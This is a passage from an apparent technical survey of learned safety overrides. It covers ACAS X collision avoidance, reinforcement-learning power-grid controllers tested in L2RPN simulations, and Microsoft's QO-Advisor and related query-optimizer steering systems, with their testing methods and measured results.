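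The optimiser finds the policy with the lowest total penalty, but the penalties it is given may not reflect what pilots need. Holland and colleagues tuned them over fifteen months and nine versions. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further one, which in effect caps reversals at one per encounter. They also added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one, so that ACAS X is more likely to advise "level off" than a steep climb when both would work.

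### From the table to an advisory

Sensors don't give the exact state, so ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and updates the set every second. It averages each advisory's penalty over these states and chooses the advisory with the lowest average.

In a made-up example, the intruder is either slightly below or slightly above. "Climb" has a penalty of 20 if the intruder is below and 300 if it is above, "descend" has the reverse, and no advisory has a penalty of 120 either way. If the intruder is below with a probability of 70%, "climb" has an expected penalty of 104 and is the best choice. At 60%, its expected penalty is 132, so ACAS X issues no advisory yet. The method is an approximation, because the values in the table are calculated as if the state will be known exactly from the next second onwards.

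The engineers can add penalties at this stage to handle requirements that are hard to include in the model. For example, penalties can discourage descents near the ground and keep two equipped aircraft from moving in the same direction. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its advisory first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft's system then heavily penalizes every advisory that would conflict with that message.

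The table can select only from a short list of advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lists 16, plus "clear of conflict", which means no action is necessary. The mildest limit vertical speed and require no change if the aircraft already complies. The strongest require a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute, and ACAS X can issue them only after a weaker advisory in the same direction. This rule restricts the sequence of commands as well as each command, whereas MCAS could repeat its nose-down command indefinitely.

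A small menu of advisories makes the override's behaviour easier to predict and test, but it doesn't strictly limit how far the aircraft departs from its plan. "Climb" sets a minimum rate, so the pilot may climb faster. Even a mild advisory can cause a collision if it keeps an aircraft in the wrong place, so limiting harm depends on choosing the right advisory at the right time.

### Waiting and staying silent

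When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the best action can be to wait, even though this position looks the most dangerous. The intruder may drift up or down, and an early advisory could send the other aircraft the same way. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no similar delay.

A simplified calculation shows why waiting can be better than issuing an advisory immediately. Suppose that the penalty is 1,000 for a collision, 10 for an advisory and 50 for a reversal, and that the intruder is equally likely to drift up or down. Advising a climb now incurs a penalty of 10, plus 50 if the intruder also goes up, for an average of 35. Waiting a few seconds reveals the direction, so one advisory is enough. If the delay adds a 1% chance of collision, the expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20, and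 waiting is better. If it adds a 5% chance, the expected penalty is 10 + 50 = 60, and ACAS X should advise now.

Issuing no advisory can also be optimal when a collision is only seconds away. If pilots always took exactly five seconds to respond, an advisory issued four seconds before a collision would incur the penalty for alerting without preventing the collision. Some pilots respond faster, so the model behind the actual table includes a range of delays, and the table keeps issuing advisories closer to a collision than it would with a fixed five-second delay.

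When a system gives no advisory in the last few seconds before a near collision, an auditor can usefully check whether an earlier advisory would have had a lower expected cost, given what the sensors showed at the time. The mistake may not have been made in those last few seconds.

### Results against TCAS

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which simulated both systems on several large sets of encounters. One set comes from LLCEM, the laboratory's statistical model of US air traffic, and another, TRAMS, consists of recorded encounters from busy airspace around US airports.

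| Measure | Encounter set | Number of encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of near collision | LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| Probability of near collision | SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| Probability of near collision | SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | TRAMS | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
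| Reversals | TRAMS | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS X had fewer near collisions than TCAS in every set and issued about half as many alerts on TRAMS. Simply raising the thresholds in TCAS would probably reduce alerts but lead to more collisions. The improvement in both measures suggests that ACAS X is better at identifying which encounters need an advisory.

The safety gain depends heavily on the encounter set. The 54% figure comes from the smallest set, where near collisions under TCAS were almost 200 times as common as in LLCEM. The alert figure may be too favourable, because TRAMS contains encounters that set off TCAS in real flights and so probably lacks cases in which only ACAS X would alert.

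Prototype results also showed a larger reduction in risk. In 2013, Holland and colleagues reported a 59% lower collision risk than TCAS on encounters from a US traffic model, while the later version's risk was 20% lower than TCAS on LLCEM. The software and test conditions may have differed in several ways, but the earlier figure is a poor guide to the later system.

The 2013 results separate *unresolved* near collisions, which would have happened anyway, from *induced* ones, which happen only because of an advisory. For every 1,000 near collisions without any system, TCAS left about 36, of which 16 were induced, and ACAS X left about 15, of which 8 were induced. The override therefore caused more than half of the remaining near collisions with ACAS X, although it prevented far more than it caused.

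The optimiser can do badly in situations that its model omits. An early prototype issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. The engineers had not modelled these approaches. They later developed a variant, ACAS Xo, in which the pilot selects an aircraft and the system uses a separate table for it during such procedures.

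Pilot compliance may matter more than the choice of system. With TCAS, one unresponsive pilot raises the risk ratio about sixfold, a larger change than any difference between the two systems in the table. Rorie (2023) tested pilots in a simulator with ACAS Xr, a version intended for helicopters. The pilots consistently responded to advisories in under five seconds, but in most conditions they did not fully comply with 10–18% of the advisories. In one hovering condition, they did not fully comply with 40%, because the advisories called for descents at low altitude.

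### Testing for failures that almost never happen

Near collisions are too rare for real flights to provide enough test cases, so engineers build an *encounter model*, a statistical model that generates realistic pairs of flight paths. For US airspace, they collected nine months of radar tracks, found the encounters in them and fitted two linked sets of probabilities, one for the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft and one for how these change from moment to moment. The model has to preserve relationships between variables. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster.

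Even simulation may need too many runs. If the probability of a near collision is one in a billion, engineers need billions of simulated encounters to measure it. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. If a certain kind of encounter appears 100 times as often in the sample as in reality, each counts as one hundredth of an encounter.

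These estimates are only as accurate as the encounter model. Engineers who have no radar data for a new type of aircraft must rely on expert judgement about how it will fly. The standard simulations also assume that pilots respond in certain ways, but real pilots may respond differently.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures directly. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the random choices in a simulator, such as how the pilots fly when no advisory is active. They rewarded the search for causing a near collision and penalized it less the closer it got to one. They also rewarded likely sequences of events more than unlikely ones, since almost any system fails if another aircraft behaves strangely enough.

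Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft, both carrying an ACAS X prototype, and found near collisions in 18. They chose situations likely to lead to trouble and the search then looked for the worst plausible events, so 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails in use. In one case, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an advisory to climb. That pilot then started the climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late. The simulated sensors were perfect and the pilots complied fully, so timing alone was enough to cause a near collision. Lee and colleagues also developed a version of the search that runs two simulators side by side and looks for cases where ACAS X fails but TCAS does not.

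A search can miss failures, while a formal proof can rule them out, but only under stated assumptions. Cleaveland and colleagues note that checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. They instead prove that each advisory prevents a near collision as long as the aircraft stays within a certain region of positions and speeds and the pilot follows the advisory in any permitted way. If an advisory takes the aircraft outside that region, engineers can look for a counterexample, a sequence of permitted moves by the two aircraft that ends in a near collision.

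Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre independently, even in ways that increase the danger. They still have to limit how sharply it can accelerate, because no advisory can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Such a proof covers only safety, so an override that passes it could still issue thousands of needless advisories.

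The ACAS X team used flight tests to check the simulator against real behaviour and get pilots' opinions. It flew 279 scripted encounters during two major test campaigns, always keeping the aircraft safely apart, so these flights couldn't measure the rate of near collisions. The team then spent nine months evaluating the system on flights across the United States with ordinary airline pilots. As a result, it changed the logic for the milder "traffic" alerts, which prompt pilots to look for another aircraft, and adjusted the tracking software.

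RTCA, the US body that sets these standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Regulators could approve it partly because every manufacturer uses the same published code and table. Monitoring continues after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a record that researchers and regulators can collect. These broadcasts help identify false triggers, but finding missed triggers requires other data, such as radar tracks of aircraft that came close without an advisory. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) warns that both systems rely on transponder data they cannot authenticate, so false data could cause false triggers.

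### Neural networks and the position in 2026

A neural network could store the same decisions in less memory, or handle vertical and horizontal manoeuvres together. A single table for both would need terabytes, so the versions of ACAS X for drones use two separate tables. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to compress a table from gigabytes to megabytes, which produced a network that couldn't complete its calculations once per second, the rate ACAS X requires.

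Cone and colleagues worked on a network trained by deep reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error in simulation. A previous version had performed worse than the tables, partly because its costs were poorly tuned. Each update also took about 41 times as long as with the table-based method. Using faster processor instructions and removing a feature that looks ahead for conflicts reduced this to about 11 times. These neural versions are research systems, while ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses the optimised table.

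ACAS Xa runs on the same equipment as TCAS, and the two can coordinate their advisories, so airlines don't all have to switch at once. In February 2025, the European Union amended its rules to let large aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS (European Union, 2025). Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X enters service.

The next version, ACAS Xr, is meant to protect helicopters. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended in the accident, which they cite as a reason to extend protection to helicopters. The draft ACAS Xr standard went out for comment in March 2026, according to *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026), a notice from the European standards body EUROCAE.

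## What do learned overrides achieve on simulated power grids?

Engineers could compute ACAS X's decisions in advance because a vertical encounter has only five variables and a short list of advisories. A transmission grid has thousands of measurements and tens of thousands of possible switching actions, so nobody can tabulate the best action for every state. In 2019, RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) to test whether reinforcement learning could help operate a grid. The series ran until 2023, and researchers still test grid controllers on Grid2Op, the simulator RTE built for the competitions.

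### The rules of the game

A line's capacity is its thermal limit, the most current it can carry without overheating. Most controllers monitor $\rho_{\max}$, the highest ratio of current to thermal limit on any line. Power spreads over all the available paths, so operators can't send it down a chosen line, but they can change the paths. Each substation in the simulator has two *busbars*, conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. Moving one end of a line to the other busbar can draw power away from an overloaded line, and it costs almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output.

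A substation with $n$ connections has $2^{n-1}$ different arrangements, before excluding those that would cut off a consumer or a generator. Five connections give 16 arrangements, and 17 give 65,536. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) used one region of a 118-substation grid, where one substation accounted for more than 97.9% of the 66,918 possible switching actions. Designers therefore shorten the list of actions before training, often by running a search program on many scenarios and keeping the actions it picks most frequently.

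The simulator applies a separate cooldown to each line and substation. In Lehna and colleagues' version, the cooldown lasts three steps for a line the controller disconnected and at least ten for a line that tripped. By default, a controller can change one substation and one line per step. Under the newer rules in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), it can change one of each in every region of the grid, and a line disconnects immediately if its loading passes a hard limit.

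The game ends in a blackout if any consumer or generator loses its connection. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and keeping the power on to the end of every scenario scores 80. The remaining 20 points reward low operating costs and low energy losses.

### Which parts are learned

The controller of Hassouna and colleagues, used earlier as the first example of a rare override, follows the usual pattern. Suppose the busiest line is at 94%, above the 90% threshold. In simulation, the network's top-ranked action would raise that line to 96%, so the controller rejects it. The second would lower it to 88%, so the controller carries it out. The controller never tries the actions further down the list, though one of them might have lowered the line to 75%.

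Engineers wrote the trigger and the simulation check by hand, and only the ranking of actions is learned. The controller works down the whole list if necessary, so it acts whenever at least one permitted action passes the check, even if the network ranks the actions badly. An auditor with the measurements and the simulator can therefore tell whether the override will act in a given state without examining the network. The network determines which passing action the controller takes, so it also affects the states that follow.

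A winning entry in the 2019 competition introduced the trigger under the name "warning flag". According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), every later L2RPN solution used one. The thresholds collected in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* range from 60% to 100% and average about 93%.

### What the learned ranking adds

Hassouna and colleagues trained their network on the decisions of a greedy search program, which uses the same 90% trigger, simulates every permitted action and takes the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. The usual way to imitate such a program is to give the network a *hard label*, the program's top choice. They instead used *soft labels*, which give every action a share of the credit according to its simulated result:

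$$\Psi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{(1-\rho_{\max}(s,a))/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{(1-\rho_{\max}(s,a'))/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

If three actions would leave the busiest line at 80%, 81% and 90%, their soft labels would be about 73%, 27% and almost zero. A hard label would give the first action 100% and the other two zero, even though the second is nearly as good as the first.

They tested the controllers on 52 scenarios, each simulating one week, and repeated the tests with 20 random seeds. The table compares the main versions. "N-1" is the industry rule that a grid must stay secure if any single component fails.

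| Controller | Mean score | Median steps survived (of 2,016) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy search, no learning | 37.9 | 1,014 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| Graph network, soft labels and N-1 check | 44.4 | 1,299 |
| Earlier reinforcement learning agent | 39.4 | 1,026 |
| Earlier agent with target layouts | 41.8 | 1,263 |

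The greedy search, which involves no learning, accounts for most of the improvement over doing nothing. It raises median survival from 19 hours to three and a half days, and the best learned ranking adds about another day. Even with that ranking, the median run ends in a blackout before the week is over.

The comparison between hard and soft labels is the cleanest test of the ranking, because both networks use the same trigger, action list and simulation check. Switching from hard to soft labels adds 5.6 points for the graph network and 3.2 points for a simpler network without the graph structure. Hassouna and colleagues suggest that soft labels teach the network to prefer actions that work in many situations, and that such actions leave the grid in a better state for later steps. The experiment shows that the ranking matters but doesn't test this explanation.

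The headline 17% improvement over the greedy program comes from the version with the N-1 check, so it reflects some extra simulation as well as learning. Without that check, the improvement is 16%. When no option gets below 90%, the greedy program still acts but the learned controller does nothing, and this may explain some of the improvement.

A software fix also raised the earlier reinforcement learning agent's mean score from 37.1 to 39.4, with no change to what the agent had learned. Before Hassouna and colleagues made the fix, the simulator rejected any action that tried to assign an out-of-service line to a busbar, which ruled out every switching action at the substations at both ends of the line. All the scores in the table include the fix.

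### Better rules against reinforcement learning

Lehna and colleagues asked how much of a successful grid controller's performance comes from learning. They started from the runner-up entry in one track of a 2020 competition. That entry included a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learning agent. They improved the rules in two stages and then gave the learned agent the same improvements. Each agent ran 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds.

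| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Original rules | 38.4 |
| Rules with N-1 actions | 41.9 |
| Rules with N-1 actions and restoring the original layout | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with both improvements | 49.1 |

The learned agent's lead of 0.2 points is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.85). The biggest gain, 7 points, came from restoring the original layout when the highest loading was below 80%. This changes the default, since it applies only when the trigger hasn't fired. The N-1 stage added 3.4 points, but it also enlarged the list of permitted actions from 208 to 508, so the extra actions may explain part of the gain.

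These results agree with those of Hassouna and colleagues more closely than the headline figures suggest. Lehna and colleagues' network first learned to imitate the rule-based agent's top choices, then learned by trial and error, and it performed about as well as that agent. In Hassouna and colleagues' later study, networks that imitated the greedy program's top choices also performed about as well as that program, and only soft labels produced a clear gain.

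Some competition entries did well without learning. The teams in second and third place in 2022 both searched lists of actions by simulation. The second-placed team had also tried reinforcement learning but couldn't improve on its search. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still uses exhaustive one-step simulation as a standard comparison.

Learning has a clearer advantage in speed. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, the greedy search took about 370 milliseconds per decision on a 14-substation grid, while a learned agent took about 2. The gap matters more when each action takes more computation to check. Testing 2,030 actions against the loss of each of 185 lines would take about 375,000 simulations. Hassouna and colleagues' N-1 version tests only the ten actions its neural network ranks highest, which takes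 1,850. The learned ranking can therefore be useful even when it is no better than a full search, because it makes a stricter safety check practical.

### The effect of the threshold and the other rules

The same survey also tests the trigger directly. It trains a controller with PPO on the 14-substation grid, using a threshold of 95%, and then runs the trained network with four different thresholds. This controller carries out its chosen switching actions without simulating them first. The figures are averages over five training runs, on scenarios of about four weeks.

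| Threshold in use | Scenarios completed | Steps survived | Different switching actions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 19% | 64 |
| 90% | 42.4% | 67% | 47 |
| 95% | 78.6% | 87% | 28 |
| 99% | 91.6% | 96% | 17 |
| Never override | 0% | 21% | – |

With a threshold of 80%, using the override was slightly worse than never using it. All four cases used the same network, so the difference comes entirely from when it was allowed to act. Unfamiliar states explain only part of the poor result at 80%, because a network trained and run at that threshold still completed only 13% of scenarios. Reviewers also had fewer kinds of action to examine when the threshold was higher.

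This is strong evidence that needless overrides do harm, at least without a check on each action. A simulation check would probably reject some harmful actions, so the best threshold for a controller like Hassouna and colleagues' could be lower. No comparison in the survey removes only the check. The closest one compares the greedy search, which relies on simulation alone, with the PPO controller, which relies on its network. With the threshold at 95%, the greedy search completed every scenario, while PPO completed 78.6%. Combining the best design choices raised the learned controller's completion rate to 94%, still below the search.

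Results from Lehna and colleagues also suggest that the check contributes a lot. Before reinforcement learning, their network's first choice matched the rule-based agent's only 37% of the time, but the rule-based agent's action was among the network's top 20 choices 92% of the time. A controller that simulates those choices in order can therefore recover from a poor first choice.

Performance also depends on how many actions the override can choose from. In the survey's experiments, the greedy search completed all scenarios when it could choose from 133 actions, 98% with 73 and only 19% with 9. A short list limits what the override can do and makes it easier to review, but shortening it too far removes most of the benefit.

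### What a loading threshold misses

A threshold on current loading can miss a grid that is one fault away from a cascade. Real operators work to the N-1 rule, so they would treat such a grid as a problem even at moderate loading.

From 2020, some of the competitions included an adversary that disconnects lines without warning. In the survey's experiments, a controller facing such attacks did worse when it acted earlier. A network trained against the adversary survived 1.7% of steps with a threshold of 80% and 7.0% with a threshold of 99%. Lowering the threshold makes the controller act on more states with high loading, but these may not be the states where a line failure would be most dangerous.

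None of the survey's controllers completed a scenario against the adversary, and the greedy search survived 9% of steps. An earlier study found that losing certain lines made this small grid almost impossible to operate, so the adversary may have been too strong for the test to show which trigger is best. Similarly, losing line 93 on the larger grid always starts a cascade within three steps, so Hassouna and colleagues leave that line out of their N-1 check.

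Hand-written rules helped more than early action. Controllers in these tests have a rule that automatically reconnects a disconnected line when this improves the situation. Turning off that rule for a trained PPO controller reduced the share of steps it survived against the adversary from 4.7% to 2.4%. Without an adversary, the rule made almost no difference because lines rarely disconnected.

The N-1 check only partly addresses sudden failures. For example, one action might bring the busiest line down to 70% but leave another line at 130% if a third line failed. A second action might leave the busiest line at 85%, rising to 95% after the worst failure. The greedy search would choose the first action, while a search with the N-1 check would choose the second. In Hassouna and colleagues' test, the check added only 0.6 points to the mean score, and the standard deviation between seeds was more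 than 3 points. In both their controller and Lehna and colleagues', the N-1 rule affects which action the controller takes after the trigger fires, but it doesn't make the trigger fire when a moderately loaded grid is vulnerable to a failure.

Other designs try to look further ahead:

- Some competition entries simulate doing nothing for one step and compare the predicted loading with the threshold, so the trigger can respond to a rise that hasn't happened yet.
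- The "target layouts" agent in the first table starts at 85% because it may need several switching actions to reach a layout that has proved robust before. It scored 2.4 points more than the version without target layouts, though the gain could come from the multi-step plan as much as from the earlier start.
- The winner of the 2022 competition used a tree search, which explores sequences of actions and can detect a critical situation several steps in advance.
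- In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, the controller receives a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour and the time until each line's next scheduled outage. A trigger with this information could act before planned maintenance, though not before an unexpected failure.

Loading that hovers around the threshold causes the flickering described earlier. In one July scenario, Lehna and colleagues saw their rule-based agent switch substations back and forth for days, which they call "not ideal for a real substation". They suggest that such loading may have been the cause. The 2022 winner's code sets a minimum time between restorations of the standard layout. De Mol and colleagues' controller restores it only between 3 and 6 a.m., when the grid tends to be more stable.

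### How close this is to a control room

Hassouna and colleagues intend their system only as decision support, with qualified operators making the final choice, but their scores come from a controller that acts on its own every five minutes. An operator might reject a harmful recommendation but might also act too late, since an overloaded line in the simulator trips after about 15 minutes. Measuring either effect would require tests with operators.

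The simulator leaves out part of an operator's job. It handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand automatically, and every competition gave each substation exactly two busbars. Checking actions by simulation is also easier than on a real grid, because the check uses the same software model of the grid as the test, whereas a real operator's model may contain errors. The check's forecasts can still be wrong.

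Grid companies have taken part in this research. Lehna and colleagues include staff from RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT, and the 2022 winners published a follow-up on fitting their controller into operators' existing routines. But all the results above come from simulation, and the survey lists the gap between test grids and real ones as an unsolved problem.

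## How did a production database limit its learned overrides?

The grid controllers have acted only in simulation, but Microsoft put a learned override called QO-Advisor into production in November 2021. It adjusts how a large database system plans its work. A mistake makes a job slower or more expensive, and users complain. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team kept such mistakes rare, mainly by testing each override in advance and storing the approved ones in a table.

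### What a query optimizer does

A database query specifies which data the user wants but not how to find them. The *query optimizer* turns the query into a plan, which sets the order for combining tables and the method for each step. Every valid plan returns the same answer, but one may take a second and another an hour. The optimizer estimates how much work each of many candidate plans would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

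These estimates depend on how many rows each step will produce, and optimizers often get that number badly wrong. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025) lists several outdated assumptions behind the errors, including that the conditions in a query are independent. Suppose 5% of a firm's customers live in France and 1% live in Paris. A query for customers in Paris, France, matches 1% of them, but an optimizer that multiplies the two shares expects 0.05%, a twentieth of the true number.

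An underestimate like this can lead the optimizer to choose a loop join, which searches one table again for every row of another. A loop join works well for a few rows but very badly for many. In *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) report that banning loop joins in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, made one test query three times as fast and another almost 50 times slower. A learned component could therefore improve on the default, but no single change of settings suits every query.

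### Choosing a hint for every query

QO-Advisor built on Bao, a research system that steers PostgreSQL with *hints*, settings that switch certain methods on or off. For each query, PostgreSQL produces a plan under each of 48 sets of hints, and a neural network predicts how long each plan will take. Bao runs one of the plans, records the time and retrains the network after every 100 queries. The retraining uses a random resample of recent results, so the predictions vary a little and Bao sometimes tries plans it would otherwise have skipped.

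On one cloud machine, Bao cut the time to run 5,000 queries from over six hours to just over three. Against a commercial database with a better optimizer, it saved about 20%.

Bao makes a new choice for every query, and it experiments on queries that users are waiting for. Engineers can write an exception rule to exclude a hint that caused trouble, though Bao's lead author, Marcus, and his colleagues never needed one in their tests. Marcus recalls in *Next Steps for Learned Query Optimization*, a 2026 talk, that nearly every company his team approached refused to put such a learner into its optimizer, partly because the experiments could slow down queries without warning.

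### One change among 256 rules

QO-Advisor steers SCOPE, a system that processes petabytes of data a day for Microsoft's products. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules for building plans. Some must stay on, and engineers can switch the others on or off. More than 60% of SCOPE's jobs are recurring, meaning the same script runs repeatedly on new data. Recurring jobs that share a script belong to one *template*. Users already overrode the default rules by hand in up to 9% of daily jobs.

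The team's previous method generated 1,000 random combinations of rules for each job and tested the ten most promising. It found large savings for some jobs, but engineers couldn't tell which of the many changes had helped or done harm. In the worst case, a job used twice as much processing time as before.

QO-Advisor changes at most one rule per job. If a job gets slower, engineers know which change to examine and can undo it by restoring one setting. Zhang and colleagues say this also helped them win the trust of the team that runs SCOPE. The limit also makes the search much smaller, because about ten rules can affect a typical job's plan, and QO-Advisor chooses among ten single changes and no change instead of 1,024 combinations.

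The restriction rules out improvements that need two changes at once, like the two-switch repair described earlier. Zhang and colleagues name this restriction as the first limitation of their system.

Changing one rule can still make a plan orders of magnitude slower. In one experiment, the team picked the rule at random and stopped using cost estimates to filter the results. Some of the resulting plans were so slow that the trial runs, which normally take half a day, were unfinished after three days. The one-rule limit makes an override easy to understand and reverse, but the tests that follow do more to limit the harm.

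### The daily pipeline

The pipeline runs once a day, separately from the jobs themselves:

1. **Find the relevant rules.** The pipeline takes the records of one day's jobs, which are usually ready within three days. It switches off the rules that each plan used, has the optimizer plan the job again and repeats this until no new rules appear. On one day, about 66% of jobs had at least one rule that could change their plan. The others keep the default.
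2. **Propose a change.** A *contextual bandit*, a learner that picks one action for each case and sees only that action's result, chooses a rule to flip or leaves the job alone. Its reward is the reduction in the optimizer's own cost estimate, because running every proposal would cost too much.
3. **Recompile.** The optimizer plans the job again with the proposed change. The pipeline drops the change if this fails or if the estimated cost doesn't fall.
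4. **Run a trial.** For each template, the pipeline picks one job at random and compares it with and without the change, outside production. A trial can last at most 24 hours, and all trials share a fixed budget. A change whose trial fails or runs out of time goes no further.
5. **Predict the saving.** A simple statistical model uses the trial's results to predict the change in processing time. The change passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
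6. **Publish the result.** The template and its rule change go into a versioned file, which the optimizer consults whenever a job from that template arrives.

When a job arrives, the optimizer checks whether the job's template is in the file. If it is, the optimizer flips the listed rule. Otherwise it uses its default rules. The learned models can't react to anything new at that point, so an unfamiliar job always gets the default. Engineers can read the complete list of overrides before any of them takes effect.

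These limits cause many missed triggers. Zhang and colleagues expect only about 5% of the unique jobs in a workload to match an entry, and no job outside the recurring templates can benefit.

The bandit makes the search more efficient. In a test on 3,552 jobs, its proposals lowered the estimated cost for 34.5% of jobs, against 10.6% for random choices. They raised it for 19.5%, but the recompilation step would discard all of those proposals. As with the grid controllers, the learned component sets the order in which options are checked, and each option must pass a separate test to go ahead.

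### Why one good trial is not enough

The optimizer's cost estimates were a poor guide to actual speed. Zhang and colleagues ran 950 jobs with rule changes that lowered the estimated cost and found no real correlation with the change in running time. Over 40% of the jobs with large estimated improvements became slower.

Trial runs had a similar problem. In early tests without the prediction step, the team found changes that saved time in one week, then ran the same recurring jobs with those changes a week later. More than 40% of the jobs then had higher *latency*, the time from start to finish, than under the default. The same happened when the team measured total processing time instead.

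The cause was variation between identical runs. When the team ran each job ten times with the default rules, latency varied by more than 5% for over 90% of jobs, and by more than 100% for a few. Jobs share machines with other work, so a run can be fast or slow for reasons unrelated to its plan.

Suppose, for example, that a rule change has no effect and that a job's running time varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10%. The difference between one run with the change and one without has a standard deviation of about 14%, so the change will falsely appear to save at least 10% in about 24% of trials. When the job runs again with the change, it has an even chance of being slower than the default. Choosing the best of ten trials, as the team's previous method did, makes a false saving even more likely.

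Repeating every trial many times would have used too many resources, so the team looked for measurements that vary less. The amount of data a job reads and writes stays constant from run to run, so a plan that reads less will probably keep its advantage. The prediction step uses the amounts read and written to estimate the saving in processing time. The team focused on processing time because it was also steadier than latency. It varied by more than 5% in fewer than half of the jobs.

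The model's test set was 150 jobs from a later day. Of the jobs with a predicted saving of at least 10%, 85% saved that much and 91% saved something. So about one in 11 approved changes saved nothing or did harm.

### The results and the 1% warning

The main results cover 70 jobs that matched the table on one day, all from a single workload. The team ran them outside production before the launch, so the figures don't show how well the savings lasted in daily use.

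| Measure | All 70 jobs | Best job | Worst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time | −14.3% | almost −50% | +15% |
| Latency | −8.9% | over −90% | about +45% |
| Containers used | −52.8% | over −60% | +10% |

These savings apply only to the matched jobs. If the 5% of jobs that match are of average size, the whole workload saves about 0.7% of its processing time. That may still be worth a lot of money on hundreds of thousands of machines.

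The approval process didn't prevent all slowdowns. In the worst case, processing time rose even though the model had predicted a saving of at least 10% for every job. Latency rose by up to three times as much, because the pipeline selects changes for their effect on processing time, and limiting increases in processing time may do little to limit increases in latency.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if even 1% of jobs became slower, the complaints could easily overwhelm the team that supports SCOPE. About 20% of the matched jobs had higher latency, and matched jobs were 5% of all unique jobs, so about 1% of all unique jobs were slower. Some of those were probably slower by chance, and users won't notice every small delay. Even so, there was little room for a higher intervention rate. If the table had matched half of all jobs with the same error rate, 10% of all jobs would have been slower.

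### A learned trigger in place of the table

Akioyamen, Yi and Marcus (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLMs for Query Optimization*, tested a trigger that can handle queries that weren't in its training data. Their system, LLMSteer, uses a language model to convert a query's text into a list of numbers. A classifier then chooses between PostgreSQL's default plan and one alternative hint.

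LLMSteer cut total latency by 72% on 3,246 benchmark queries. About 31% of the queries would run faster with the hint, and LLMSteer recognised 92% of those. Only 52% of its overrides were correct. Together, these figures imply that it overrode the default on about 54% of all queries. Total latency still fell sharply because the correct overrides saved far more time than the needless ones lost.

An operator who cares only about the total would accept that exchange, but QO-Advisor's support team probably could not. The trigger is also hard to predict. Akioyamen and colleagues trained it on queries written on one line, then added line breaks and indentation that did not change the queries' meaning. Total latency rose by 27–28%, though it was still 64% below PostgreSQL's. They also don't know whether the language model had seen the benchmark queries in training, and they did not count the time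 it takes to process each query. The method did not scale to all 48 sets of hints because many were the best choice for too few queries to learn from.

### Preventing slowdowns since 2022

In 2025, Tian found that companies were still hesitant to use learned optimizers in production, and that those that did mostly kept their existing optimizer and adjusted its settings. QO-Advisor is one example. According to Marcus's talk, companies eventually accepted an approach that searches for better plans offline, stores the ones that pass a test and reuses them.

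*Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (Yi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents LimeQO, which shortens that search. LimeQO keeps a grid with a row for each query and a column for each hint. It measures a few cells and predicts the rest, since queries that respond alike to one hint tend to respond alike to others. It stops any trial that runs longer than the query's best known plan. Testing every hint on one benchmark would take 12 days. On a workload that took three hours by default, LimeQO halved the running time after an hour and a half of searching. A new query always runs on the default plan the first time.

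Yi and colleagues say that offline testing, as in QO-Advisor and a similar system called AutoSteer, ensures that no query gets slower as long as the data don't change. QO-Advisor's results don't support so strong a claim, because some of its jobs became slower after passing every test, and the week-to-week reversals came largely from measurement noise. LimeQO assumes that a query takes about the same time whenever it runs, which may be true on a dedicated server but wasn't on SCOPE.

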